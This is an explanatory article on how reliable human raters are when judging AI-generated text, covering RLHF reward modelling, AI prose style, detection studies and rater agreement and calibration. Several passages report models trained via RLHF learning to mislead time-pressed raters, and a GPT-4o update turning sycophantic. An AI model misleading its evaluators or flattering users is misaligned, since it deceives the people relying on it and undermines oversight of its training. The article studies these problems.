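# How Reliable Human Raters Are on AI Text Unlike Human Writing

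## What do human raters judge, and what would make their judgments reliable?

Human raters read text generated by language models and judge how good it is. Developers use these judgments to train models, to rank them, and to decide whether a new version is fit for release. These uses assume that a higher-rated text is a better one. That assumption is safest when raters know the subject, have time to check the text, and are reading the kind of writing they learned to judge. Rating work does not always meet these conditions.

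In one task from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), raters have three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a passage is correct. The passage is about 5,000 tokens long, or roughly 3,700 words, and would take about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Raters also see which answer a language model chose and its argument for that answer. They therefore have to skim the passage for relevant lines and rely on the model's argument, which may be defending the wrong answer.

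### Who rates, and what the ratings decide

Paid annotators do much of the rating used to train AI models. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used a screening test to choose about 40 contractors, hired through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. The work has since grown. Leaked documents seen by Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, show people reading real ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models. These contractors reportedly number in the hundreds, according to Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*. Better-paid annotators, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), include laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, full-time employees with a side job, and recent graduates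 with advanced degrees and poor job prospects.

Users also rate AI text. On Arena, a public site formerly called Chatbot Arena, visitors type in a question, read answers from two models, and vote for one or declare a tie. Arena ranks the models by these votes. ChatGPT collects thumbs up and thumbs down, and sometimes shows a user two answers side by side. Other raters are experts, such as a doctor who checks medical answers or a company's own testers who spend time with a model before launch.

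These groups can disagree, and someone then has to decide whose judgment counts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT‑4o that users in a small trial liked, though some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off. OpenAI launched the update because the users liked it. Within days it began withdrawing the update because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them when it should have corrected them or expressed doubt.

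### From a rating to a trained model

Most ratings of the kind "this answer is better than that one" (preference judgments) reach a model through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the basic recipe in three steps:

1. Developers train a language model on example answers until it can follow a user's request. For InstructGPT, the contractors wrote examples themselves.
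2. Raters compare several outputs for the same prompt, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which output a rater would prefer. InstructGPT's raters ranked between four and nine outputs at a time, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt.
3. The language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

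In the third step, the reward model scores the answers in place of the raters, so nobody has to read them. Whatever the model has learned from the raters, good or bad, now affects the training.

The usual reward model rests on the Bradley-Terry model of preference. It gives each output a score r, and the probability that a rater prefers output A to output B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

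P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 for A gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Adding the same amount to both scores changes nothing, so a score has no meaning alone. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimizing −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs. The penalty for a pair is about 0.13 if the reward model puts the chosen output 2 points above the rejected one, and about 2.13 if it puts it 2 points below.

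This calculation doesn't take into account whether an answer is true. Suppose that A is fluent and wrong, B is clumsy and right, and raters pick A 70% of the time. The best-fitting scores then put A ahead by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, so a reward model that fits the raters' choices perfectly will score the wrong answer higher. Collecting more comparisons from the same raters only makes that estimate more precise. Lambert notes that the "chosen" answer is often not correct, just the better of those on the screen, and that sometimes every answer on the screen is wrong.

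RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. For mathematics and code, developers can often use a program to check the answer and reward the model for being right, without a human rater. Human preferences matter most for qualities that are harder to check by other means, including helpfulness, tone and much of what makes an answer safe.

Wen and colleagues distinguish the true quality of an output (R*), the rating a person gives it under ordinary working conditions (R^human), and the reward model's prediction of that rating, which is used in training (R^train). The rater can misjudge the output, and the reward model can mispredict the rating. Better machine learning can reduce the second error but not the first, because the reward model learns only from the ratings. Their experiment tested whether training on R^train makes the rater's own error worse.

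### Matters of fact and matters of taste

True quality is a clear enough idea when the question has a right answer. "Who is the president of the United States?" has one, even if raters prefer a different answer. The idea is less clear when nobody can look the answer up, as when Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, printed both, and asked the reader which was better.

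Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, explains how this difference affects the rater's role. If the question is whether a chatbot has given the correct dose of a medication, the answer doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. The rater supplies evidence about it, so the developer should look for raters who know about doses. If the question is whether a phrase is offensive, the answer depends on what a community thinks, so a representative group of raters is a sensible way to find out. Coyne sees no fact to discover about whether the chatbot should sound excited or neutral, and leaves that choice largely to the developer. Raters then apply the developer's taste to cases the developer has no time to look at. On some contested political questions, such as whether a model should take a stance or decline to answer, Coyne would give a representative panel the authority to decide. The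 panel's preference is then itself the standard, so it makes little sense to call it inaccurate.

A rater who gives a reply about medication a single score is judging both the dose it states and its tone. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) points out that a single overall score hides the trade-offs a rater made to reach it. Two raters can give the same output a 3 out of 5 for unrelated reasons. The paper lists ten kinds of error that a rater might look for, including factual mistakes, self-contradiction, repetition, irrelevance and the refusal of a reasonable request.

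Instructions can also change what a rating means. Ouyang and colleagues had their raters put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so the raters often had to guess what the customer had wanted.

Coyne proposes breaking the overall judgment into separate questions, each with its own suitable raters. This costs more, and someone still has to decide how much a correct dose should count against a pleasant tone. But a single score already involves that decision, even though nobody has made it openly. Splitting the judgment also shows where raters can be tested, since a checker can establish that a rater got a fact wrong, but a preference for one goldfish poem over the other isn't a mistake.

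### Consistency, validity and calibration

A rater can be "reliable" in several senses. Consistency is how much raters agree with one another, and with themselves when they rate the same text again. Validity is how closely their ratings track the quality they are supposed to measure. Calibration is how well their confidence matches their accuracy, so a well-calibrated rater who claims to be 75% sure is right in about 75% of such cases.

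Consistency is the cheapest to measure, because nobody needs to know the right answer. Raw agreement flatters raters, though, since two people who guess will agree part of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters make the same choice on 70% of pairs and each picks the left-hand answer half the time, chance alone would give 50% agreement, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.4. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The correction grows when one verdict is much more common than the other. If both raters accept 90% of outputs, chance agreement is 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so raters who agree 82% of the time have a kappa of 0.

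Ratings can have a high kappa without being valid. Hosking and colleagues argue that raters look for shortcuts, so they tend to judge qualities that are quick to see, such as fluency, over those that take effort to check, such as factual accuracy. If all raters rely on fluency, they will agree closely, but their ratings will measure fluency. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, give three conditions under which a preference rating measures what it should. Raters must share an understanding of what they are rating, their attitudes to it must be stable, and the rating procedure must not distort their answers. "Helpful" easily fails the first condition because one rater may take it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical enough to act on.

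A developer can detect some of these failures by showing a rater the same item again weeks later, rewording it, or swapping the order of the two answers, and seeing whether the verdict changes. But a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will pass all of these checks while judging something other than what the developer intended. For matters of taste, consistency is necessary in some cases and irrelevant in others. It would be odd to fault a representative panel for disagreeing about politics when the public disagrees too.

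On matters of fact, the validity of raters' judgments is tested against a gold label, an answer established by a more trustworthy method. In the reading task above, three to five people without a time limit had settled the correct answer. For a computer program, the gold label can be whether the code passes a thorough set of tests. Developers often write gold labels themselves, and Coyne notes that a rater who matches those labels has shown an ability to think like the developer. That may be all the developer wants when raters judge tone, but a developer's labels for medication doses are only as reliable as the developer's knowledge of medicine.

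Gold labels allow two rates to be calculated for a rater who accepts or rejects outputs. The true positive rate is the share of correct outputs that the rater accepts, and the false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that the rater accepts. Suppose 80 of 100 outputs are correct, and a rater accepts 76 of them along with 10 of the 20 wrong ones. The true positive rate is 95%, the false positive rate is 50%, and overall accuracy is 86%. A rater who accepted everything without reading would still be 80% accurate. Accuracy alone can therefore hide how often raters accept wrong outputs, which is the failure that matters most for safety because it clears those outputs for training or release.

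Calibration is useful because developers could use it to decide which ratings to double-check. To measure it, raters must state their confidence honestly, and whether they do depends on their incentives. In a programming task, Wen and colleagues paid raters $9 for a correct verdict given with full confidence and $1 for a wrong one. At 75% confidence, a correct verdict earned $4 and a wrong one earned $2. An answer of "unsure" also earned $2. A rater guessing at random would therefore expect $5 from claiming certainty, $3 from claiming 75% confidence, and $2 from admitting ignorance. The researchers wanted to discourage "unsure" answers, and they warn readers not to treat the stated confidence as true probabilities. Measuring calibration properly requires a payment rule under which raters earn the most, on average, by reporting what they believe.

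### How AI text departs from the writing raters know

Raters' shortcuts make some sense for human writing. Careful prose takes people effort, and someone who explains a subject fluently and in detail often knows something about it. Judging by such signs saves time and probably works fairly well when a person wrote the text. AI text can weaken the link between these signs and quality in three ways.

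Human raters judge surface style, among other things. A language model can easily produce long, orderly, confident prose whether or not the content is sound. Lambert lists preferences for length and for certain formatting among the known biases in preference data. Raters could once take polish as a hint that a writer knew the subject, but with AI text they may be judging only the polish.

Separately, even quite plain text can be fitted to raters' approval. RLHF trains a model to produce outputs that people are likely to rate highly. Human writers also try to please their readers, but they do not usually revise against a statistical model of thousands of readers' choices. If raters like to hear that they are right, training can push a model toward telling them so. Their ratings also provide no training signal against the kinds of mistakes they regularly overlook. Because the text has adapted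 to the people judging it, their errors are harder to dismiss as noise that will average out.

Finally, some AI output takes a form that a person wouldn't use, such as a machine-generated proof thousands of lines long, or working notes in a clipped shorthand that helped the model reach an answer. Raters may have no useful shortcuts for judging such text and may be unable to follow it even with plenty of time. They can still choose a preferred output, and their choice will look the same in the data as one from a rater who understood every line.

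## How does AI text differ from human writing, and do raters notice?

Researchers usually measure the style of AI text by having a model and a person write the same piece, then counting the features of each version. Software can easily tell the two apart from these counts. Most people can't tell them apart by reading, although those who work with AI text every day often can.

### Grammar and vocabulary

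In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) compared six language models' continuations of 12,000 English texts with what the human authors had written next. The texts included academic papers, news, fiction and television scripts. The researchers gave each model roughly the first 500 words of a text and asked for 500 more in the same style. OpenAI's GPT-4o used present participial clauses at 5.3 times the human rate. One of its sentences has two: "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows." GPT-4o also used nominalizations (nouns built from verbs or adjectives, such as "development") at about twice the human rate, and passive verbs with no stated agent at about half the human rate.

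Some individual words stood out even more. GPT-4o used "tapestry" at 155 times the human rate and in 23% of its outputs, which included news and academic prose, where the word is more out of place than in a novel. A classifier using only 66 grammatical and stylistic features mistook 4.2% of the models' texts for human writing.

People who let a model write for them end up with a similar style. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use a small OpenAI model however they liked. Compared with essays by people working alone, those that came largely from the model had about 50% fewer pronouns, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives. The first person was mostly absent. People working alone tended to argue from experience, while the model's essays relied more on statistics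 and expert opinion and were more likely to take no side.

Asking a model only to edit doesn't avoid the problem. The same researchers took 86 student essays on self-driving cars, written before ChatGPT existed, and had three models revise them. The students' own revisions had typically changed the frequency of each part of speech by less than 5%. The models cut pronouns by 40–60%, and by 31–56% even when told to make minimal edits.

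### Formatting

Chatbots also tend to write documents with headings, bullet points and bold type. They format these in markdown, a plain-text notation in which, for example, asterisks around a word make it bold. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) argues that models learn this habit from the large amount of markdown in their training text, and that their frequent use of em dashes is a remnant of it.

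Freeburg had 12 models write essays on ten everyday topics, with and without an instruction to use plain prose. The instruction removed nearly all the headings, bullets and bold type but often left the em dashes. GPT-4.1 used 10.6 em dashes per 1,000 words without the instruction and 9.1 with it. Meta's Llama models used none in either case. Eight published essays by people averaged 3.2 per 1,000 words but ranged from 0.3 to 17.1, so frequent em dashes in a single text are weak evidence of who wrote it.

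### Variety

An AI text can look ordinary on its own and still resemble hundreds of others. Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026), in *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, compared the opening paragraphs of New York Times articles with paragraphs that models wrote from the same headlines. One of their measures was the Shannon index:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of all grammatical constructions that belong to type i. A writer who used two constructions equally often would score 0.69, and a writer who used one of them 90% of the time would score 0.33. The newspaper's prose hardly changed between 2023 and 2025. The 2023 models were base models, trained only to continue text. They used a narrower range of grammar than the journalists but a wider range of word types. The newer models, which were also trained to follow instructions, used a narrower range of both than the older models. This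 seems to be partly because their paragraphs contained fewer names, dates and measurements.

Models also make other people's prose more uniform. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) summarizes a study by Zhivar Sourati and colleagues, in which three models rewrote thousands of human texts and reduced the variation in writing complexity by 21–50%. In 87% of cases, the rewrite scored above 0.95 for similarity of meaning to the original. But Abdulhai and colleagues found that models often changed an essay's conclusion, sometimes when asked only to fix its grammar. Both findings can be true, because changing a few words can reverse a conclusion while barely changing the similarity score.

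The sameness extends to repeated answers from a single model. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, asked several models 100 open-ended questions, 50 times each, and found that a model's answers to the same question often read like paraphrases of one another. Preference judgments often compare two outputs from the same model, and if the content is nearly identical, a rater has little to judge except wording and layout.

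### Do human ratings cause these differences?

Base models write more like people than finished chatbots do. Reinhart and colleagues found that the base versions of Llama 3 used most features at close to human rates, while the instruction-tuned versions were much further off. Larger models were no closer to human style than smaller ones. Instruction tuning therefore seems responsible for much of the style. But it usually combines fine-tuning on example answers with training on preferences, and Reinhart and colleagues say developers publish too little about this training to identify the cause.

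Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tried to test the role of preferences directly. They had the base and finished versions of a small Llama model continue thousands of biomedical abstracts. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base model's text and 51.4 times in the finished model's. They then had the finished model write many versions of the same abstract, and paired a version containing many words that the finished model overused with one of similar length containing few. They left out versions with notorious AI words such as "delve", which readers may have learned to dislike. To imitate the rating workforce, they recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, from countries where English is widely used. These raters chose the version with more overused words 52.4% of the time.

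In the Bradley-Terry model, a 52.4% win rate corresponds to a score lead of only about 0.1. This could still matter, because RLHF pushes a model toward higher-scoring text even when the lead is slight. But the evidence for the preference is weaker than it appears, because the main significance test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, although each person gave up to 20. A second analysis allows for differences between people and between pairs, and its figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. The 52.4% win rate is therefore only one and a half standard errors above an even split, a difference that chance could easily produce.

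When the word-rich version contained "nuanced", the most overused word of all, however, participants preferred it only 46.6% of the time. Juzek and Ward suspect that the word had become conspicuous enough to put readers off. They also excluded nearly half of the participants, mostly for failing attention checks. This is normal in online research, but it may have removed the hurried readers who are most likely to take an impressive word as a sign of quality.

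Juzek and Ward attributed the gap between the two Llama versions to preference training, partly because they knew of no evidence that fine-tuning on examples leads to word overuse. Later work doesn't settle whether it does, but shows that such fine-tuning can greatly reduce the variety in a model's answers. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers released copies from each stage of training. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows this variety at each stage as a percentage of the base model's.

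| Olmo 3 version | Fine-tuning on examples | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (skips the first two stages) | none | none | −7 | 93% |

In both Think and Instruct, variety dropped most before any preference data entered the training. Think's drop was probably so steep because its examples came from just two other AI models. In the preference stage, a GPT model made some of the judgments that Instruct learned from, so that column doesn't isolate the effect of human raters. Some of the lost variety also had little value, since on one set of programming tasks most of it had consisted of wrong answers.

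Even within one family of models, the training stage that narrows writing more can differ. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible continuations at each step, in stories written by the older OLMo 2 models. In the 7-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning reduced it by 42% and preference training by 21%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning reduced it by 15% and preference training by 26%.

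Some habits originate earlier, in the text the base model learned from. Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned a base model on about 1,000 examples, one of which compared time to a sandwich. When they asked the model for metaphors about time, 48% of its attempts called time a river and none used the sandwich. The model did learn the sandwich comparison once the researchers had repeated the example five to seven times. They conclude that fine-tuning mostly brings out patterns already in the base model. Freeburg found that it can also suppress them. One Llama model used a few em dashes in its base version and none in its finished version.

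There is therefore strong evidence that training after the base stage makes AI text less varied and less like human writing, and moderate evidence that preference training in particular reduces variety. Besides the Olmo results, Gude and colleagues cite an earlier comparison by Kirk and colleagues, in which RLHF left a model's output significantly less diverse than fine-tuning alone. The evidence that human raters are responsible for particular words and constructions in AI text is still mostly circumstantial. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), for example, calls RLHF "probably the decisive" source of the "not X but Y" pattern in AI prose, but acknowledges that this is only an inference.

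### Can readers recognize AI text?

How well readers recognize AI text shows whether they notice the habits of AI prose. This matters even when raters compare two AI outputs and don't need to guess who wrote them, because raters can't correct for a habit they don't notice.

Most readers do little better than chance at spotting AI text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 people tried to identify AI-generated self-presentations and were right 50–52% of the time. In another study it cites, training raised readers' accuracy on text from GPT-3, an older model, to only about 55%.

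It also cites a study of poetry in which readers' accuracy was 46.6%, below chance. The 1,634 participants each read ten poems, five by a well-known poet such as Chaucer, Dickinson or Eliot and five that ChatGPT had written in that poet's style. They were more likely to judge an AI poem to be human than a real one. In a second experiment, another 696 people rated ten of the poems on seven-point scales. The AI poems scored about one point higher for overall quality, and also higher for rhythm and beauty. Yet people who believed the poems were by AI gave lower ratings than people who believed they were by humans. The researchers suggest that the AI poems were simpler and easier to enjoy, and that readers took their enjoyment as a sign of a human author because they expected AI poetry to be bad.

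Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, found some readers who were much better at spotting AI text. They hired freelancers to judge 300 nonfiction articles, half by journalists and half by AI models, in five rounds of 60. In two rounds, they disguised the AI articles by paraphrasing them or prompting the model to sound more human. Five of the freelancers regularly used AI for writing work such as editing and copywriting. Their majority vote was wrong about one of the 300 articles.

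Four other freelancers, who never used AI or didn't use it for writing, judged only the first round. They flagged 57% of the AI articles as AI-written, but also about 52% of the human ones. Even so, they rated their confidence 4.0 out of 5 on average, not far below the experienced group's 4.4.

The inexperienced readers took any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI. They also expected people to make fewer grammatical mistakes than a model, when people make more. The experienced readers knew which words models overuse and recognized stock structures, such as a vaguely optimistic ending. Experience with the genre doesn't seem to help in the same way, since people in the poetry study who often read poetry were no better than others at spotting the AI poems.

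Experience with AI text is probably the main reason the two studies' results differ, but there are others. The articles were longer than the poems, which gave readers more evidence. A majority vote also hides individual mistakes. Individually, the five experienced readers were right about 91% of the time on average, and one of them caught only 17% of the undisguised articles from o1-pro, an OpenAI reasoning model, and none of the disguised ones. The group was also small and selected. Russell and colleagues found one excellent detector among their first five recruits, then looked for four more people with a similar background. All four did well, which supports the link with experience, but people who edit for a living may simply read more closely than others.

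Text from newer models still has recognizable patterns. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) reports that models such as Claude Fable 5.2 can recognize AI prose from a single sample and often name the company whose model produced it. It is less clear whether experienced people can still do as well, because Russell and colleagues used AI articles from models released in 2024.

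### Recognizing AI text and valuing it

Readers who spot AI text may still like it. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) asked 20 specialists in language technology to compare passages from research papers with versions that GPT-3.5 had polished. Overall, the specialists rated the polished versions as clearer and more exciting, though they also expressed negative views of language models. In Abdulhai and colleagues' essay study, heavy AI users found their essays less creative and less in their own voice than people who worked alone found theirs, but the two groups were about equally satisfied with the result.

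In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) paired 134 AI answers with real users' answers to the same questions on Quora, Reddit and the Chinese site Zhihu. For each pair, 100 university students picked both the answer that looked more like a real user's work and the one they would prefer to like or endorse. By majority vote, the AI answer looked less human in 93.3% of pairs, yet the students preferred it in 60.4%. The published percentages imply that in 74 of the 134 pairs, they preferred the AI answer while judging the other more human.

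These students noticed the difference, but it often didn't deter them, so choosing raters who can recognize AI prose may do little to reduce its appeal. The size of the preference is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 52% to 68%. The students were also choosing the answer they would endorse, and nobody had checked which was correct.

Zhang and colleagues caution that, because both questions appeared on the same page, deciding which answer looked human may have influenced which one the students endorsed. Asking each question of a separate group would avoid this problem.

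## How consistent and how accurate are raters when they are tested?

Measuring how well people judge answers requires more than knowing which ones they prefer. Agreement between raters is some evidence that they judge well. The evidence is stronger if the same person gives the same verdict twice, and stronger still if raters' verdicts and confidence match answers already known to be right or wrong.

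### Agreement between raters

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the larger tests of agreement between raters on long AI text. Sixteen people with at least a master's degree compared pairs of research reports that AI systems had written on the same question, with three of them judging each of 5,651 pairs. Raters were instructed to read both reports in full before comparing them, spend 10–15 minutes on a typical pair, and give no credit for length, formatting or number of citations alone.

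Two raters chose the same report 71.4% of the time, for a kappa of 0.43, which statisticians usually call moderate agreement. All three raters agreed on 57.8% of pairs of reports, compared with the 25% that coin tosses would produce. Agreement was higher in fields where readers can check more of the claims. Kappa was 0.50 for law and regulation and 0.48 for science and technology, but 0.37 for daily life and 0.35 for the arts.

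The choices were hard because the researchers had removed reports with evident factual errors and kept only the two best for each question. But they also reviewed any batch of ratings with a kappa below 0.4, which may have raised the final figure.

It is less clear what a kappa of 0.43 means for data quality, because different patterns of rating can produce it. One possibility is that every pair contains a report that most raters would favor, and each rater picks it 82.7% of the time. Two raters would then agree on about 71.4% of pairs (0.827² + 0.173²), because both pick it or both miss it. Another possibility is that raters all agree on about 43% of the pairs and choose at random on the other 57%, which also gives about 71.4% agreement. Three votes per pair can't distinguish these possibilities, since both would produce the same share of unanimous verdicts.

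The difference matters to anyone training a model on the votes. If raters pick the favored report 82.7% of the time, a majority of three will pick it in 92% of pairs. If they guess at random on the hard pairs, more than half of the majority verdicts are noise. Lv and colleagues treat 71.4% as a practical upper limit on how well a model could predict their labels. That holds if raters are guessing on the hard pairs, but otherwise the limit could be as high as 92%.

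Raters also agree more about some qualities than others. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), eight people scored how similar two AI answers were, rather than which was better. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (a statistic related to kappa), was 0.61 for similarity of form and 0.33 for similarity of meaning. This is probably because readers can see layout at a glance but have to decide which differences in meaning count.

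Raters sometimes disagree because they use different thresholds. In *BAIT* (2026), two annotators searched 50 news articles for passages that might trigger cognitive biases. One marked negativity bias in 24 articles and the other in 11. They may have noticed much the same passages but differed over how strong one had to be to count.

### Agreement with oneself

If one answer is better than another, a rater who reverses a verdict was wrong at least once. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair used stored information about them, and the other didn't. Three days later, ten participants judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

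When people compared replies to their own questions again three days later, they preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). They did so in 34 of the 46 cases (74%) where they had first rated one answer "much better", and in 17 of the 29 (59%) where they had rated it "slightly better". A move to "about the same" counted as a change, so random answers would have matched less than half the time. Still, about a third of their preferences changed, even though raters should have the best idea of what they want when the questions are their own.

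The sample is very small. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement statistics, recommends reporting confidence intervals. If the 75 comparisons are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the overall figure is roughly 57% to 78%. The true uncertainty is larger because only ten people took part. A gap as wide as the one between "much better" and "slightly better" would arise by chance about one time in six. Strong preferences may well be more stable, but this retest is weak evidence for that. The researchers still relied on it when they tested their reward model on the 291 clearest preferences and left out 382 slight ones.

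Raters appear more consistent when they are retested within a single session. Qiu and colleagues showed their eight raters a few pairs a second time with the two answers swapped. Raters gave exactly the same score in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning, and their scores never changed by more than one point on the five-point scale. They may have remembered some of the pairs. Scores for meaning were the most repeatable, even though raters agreed with each other least about them. Each rater may have had a steady idea of "similar meaning" that others didn't share, but 24 repeats are only weak evidence for this.

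Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable ratings in PRISM, a public dataset in which people scored chatbot replies. Some people had scored exactly the same exchange more than once, and the researchers found 44 pairs of these scores that differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. The average gap in those pairs was 35 points. The researchers then sorted the pairs by the probable cause of the discrepancy.

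| Classification | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the rater had no real preference | 25 | An ordinary reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference: the rater formed a view on the spot | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact: the rater was confused or inattentive | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's words scored 47 and 1 |
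| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

Clearer instructions can't reveal a preference about "Hello" that the rater doesn't have, so developers would do best to leave those scores out. The reply about Kanye could seem balanced to the same person one day and evasive another, so telling raters which quality to judge might help.

The 44 cases can't show how common instability is, because the researchers selected them for being unstable. They also report that 136 of 683 pairs of ratings on near-identical prompts in PRISM (20%) differed by at least 15 points. But in just over half of those 136 pairs, the person was scoring two different replies, which may have deserved different scores. The classification rests on the researchers' own reading of each case. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk as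 non-attitudes, but the type of content was one factor they considered, so this result partly follows from their method.

Inconsistent ratings may not average out. In PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful prompts are, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Some of the difference in scores could arise because a person who scores nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Even so, a developer who filters out inconsistent raters may also change which prompts count as harmful.

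### Confidence and accuracy

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared people's confidence in language models' answers with whether those answers were correct, whereas agreement and retests compare ratings only with other ratings. They gave 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, along with a model's answer to each question and usually an explanation. The participants estimated the probability that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o had answered trivia questions. The researchers had chosen questions of varying difficulty, and the models answered between 50% and 63% of them correctly.

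When people read the models' ordinary explanations, they were overconfident about the exam answers. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, which is a separate skill from calibration. Someone who reports 55% confidence in every answer from a model that is right 55% of the time is well calibrated, but their confidence doesn't show which answers to double-check.

The researchers measured this skill by the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. People scored between 0.59 and 0.60, while the probabilities that the models assigned to their own answers scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The models' probabilities therefore contained information about which answers were doubtful, but the explanations conveyed little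 of it to readers.

A second experiment varied how long the explanations were and how certain they sounded. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The shortest version gave only the answer and a statement such as "I am sure". Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest version, and a statistical test moderately favored no difference between them.

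Both scores were lower than in the first experiment, probably in part because the researchers had assigned phrases such as "I am sure" and "I am not sure" regardless of how likely the model was to be right. When they reanalyzed only the cases where the phrase matched the model's internal confidence, people were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones, so people can use expressed doubt when it is informative.

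These participants mostly lacked specialist knowledge. When they overruled a model on an exam question, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions. The results therefore apply more to raters working outside their field than to experts, and the models are now old. But many raters do work outside their field, where they have little except the text to judge by.

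### Why raters can agree and be wrong

The research-report experts would have agreed 71.4% of the time if each had picked the better report in 82.7% of pairs, or if each had picked the worse report that often. The agreement rate is the same in both cases because it is the chance that two experts are both right plus the chance that they are both wrong. In the second case, a majority vote of three would choose the worse report 92% of the time, and adding more raters would raise that percentage. The agreement rate alone can't rule out the second case, though there is no reason to think these experts were wrong that often.

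Averages over many raters can look even more reassuring. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected preferences about where to place advertisements in chatbot answers. It repeatedly split the ratings into random halves and got almost the same results from each, with a reliability of about 0.97, where 1 is perfect. More raters of the same kind would therefore probably give the same result, but any weakness they share would still affect it.

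Raters seem to share such weaknesses. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people evaluating AI answers relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations. Over time they also became more willing to accept speculative content as "good enough". If a whole team's standards fall in this way, its members can still agree with each other.

Checking raters' work against gold labels can reveal errors that measuring their agreement misses. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), researchers rechecked 108 passages that crowdworkers had marked as errors in generated text and judged only 45.3% of the marks correct, although the workers had passed a qualifying task. In *Play Favorites* (2025), by contrast, annotators matched the gold labels on 210 items 91% of the time on average.

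These figures come from different tasks and measure different things. The gold labels in *Play Favorites* came from a more experienced team working to the same guidelines, so a score of 91% means the annotators applied the guidelines much as that team did. An error that both teams missed would not lower the score. Lv and colleagues mixed practice pairs into each batch and retrained any rater who fell below 80% accuracy on them, but "accuracy" meant agreement with the researchers' joint verdict.

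### Estimating quality from approval

Planting an error in a correct output provides a more independent gold label. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) describes such a test with bugs inserted into code. Contractors of the kind who rated ChatGPT's outputs spent a median of 50 minutes on each task, yet caught far fewer bugs than AI reviewers did. The contractors had some experience with the programming language but sometimes lacked the subject knowledge the task required.

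Planted errors let a developer estimate raters' false positive rate (FPR), and correct outputs their true positive rate (TPR). If p is the share of a model's outputs that are correct, then the share that raters approve is:

approval = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

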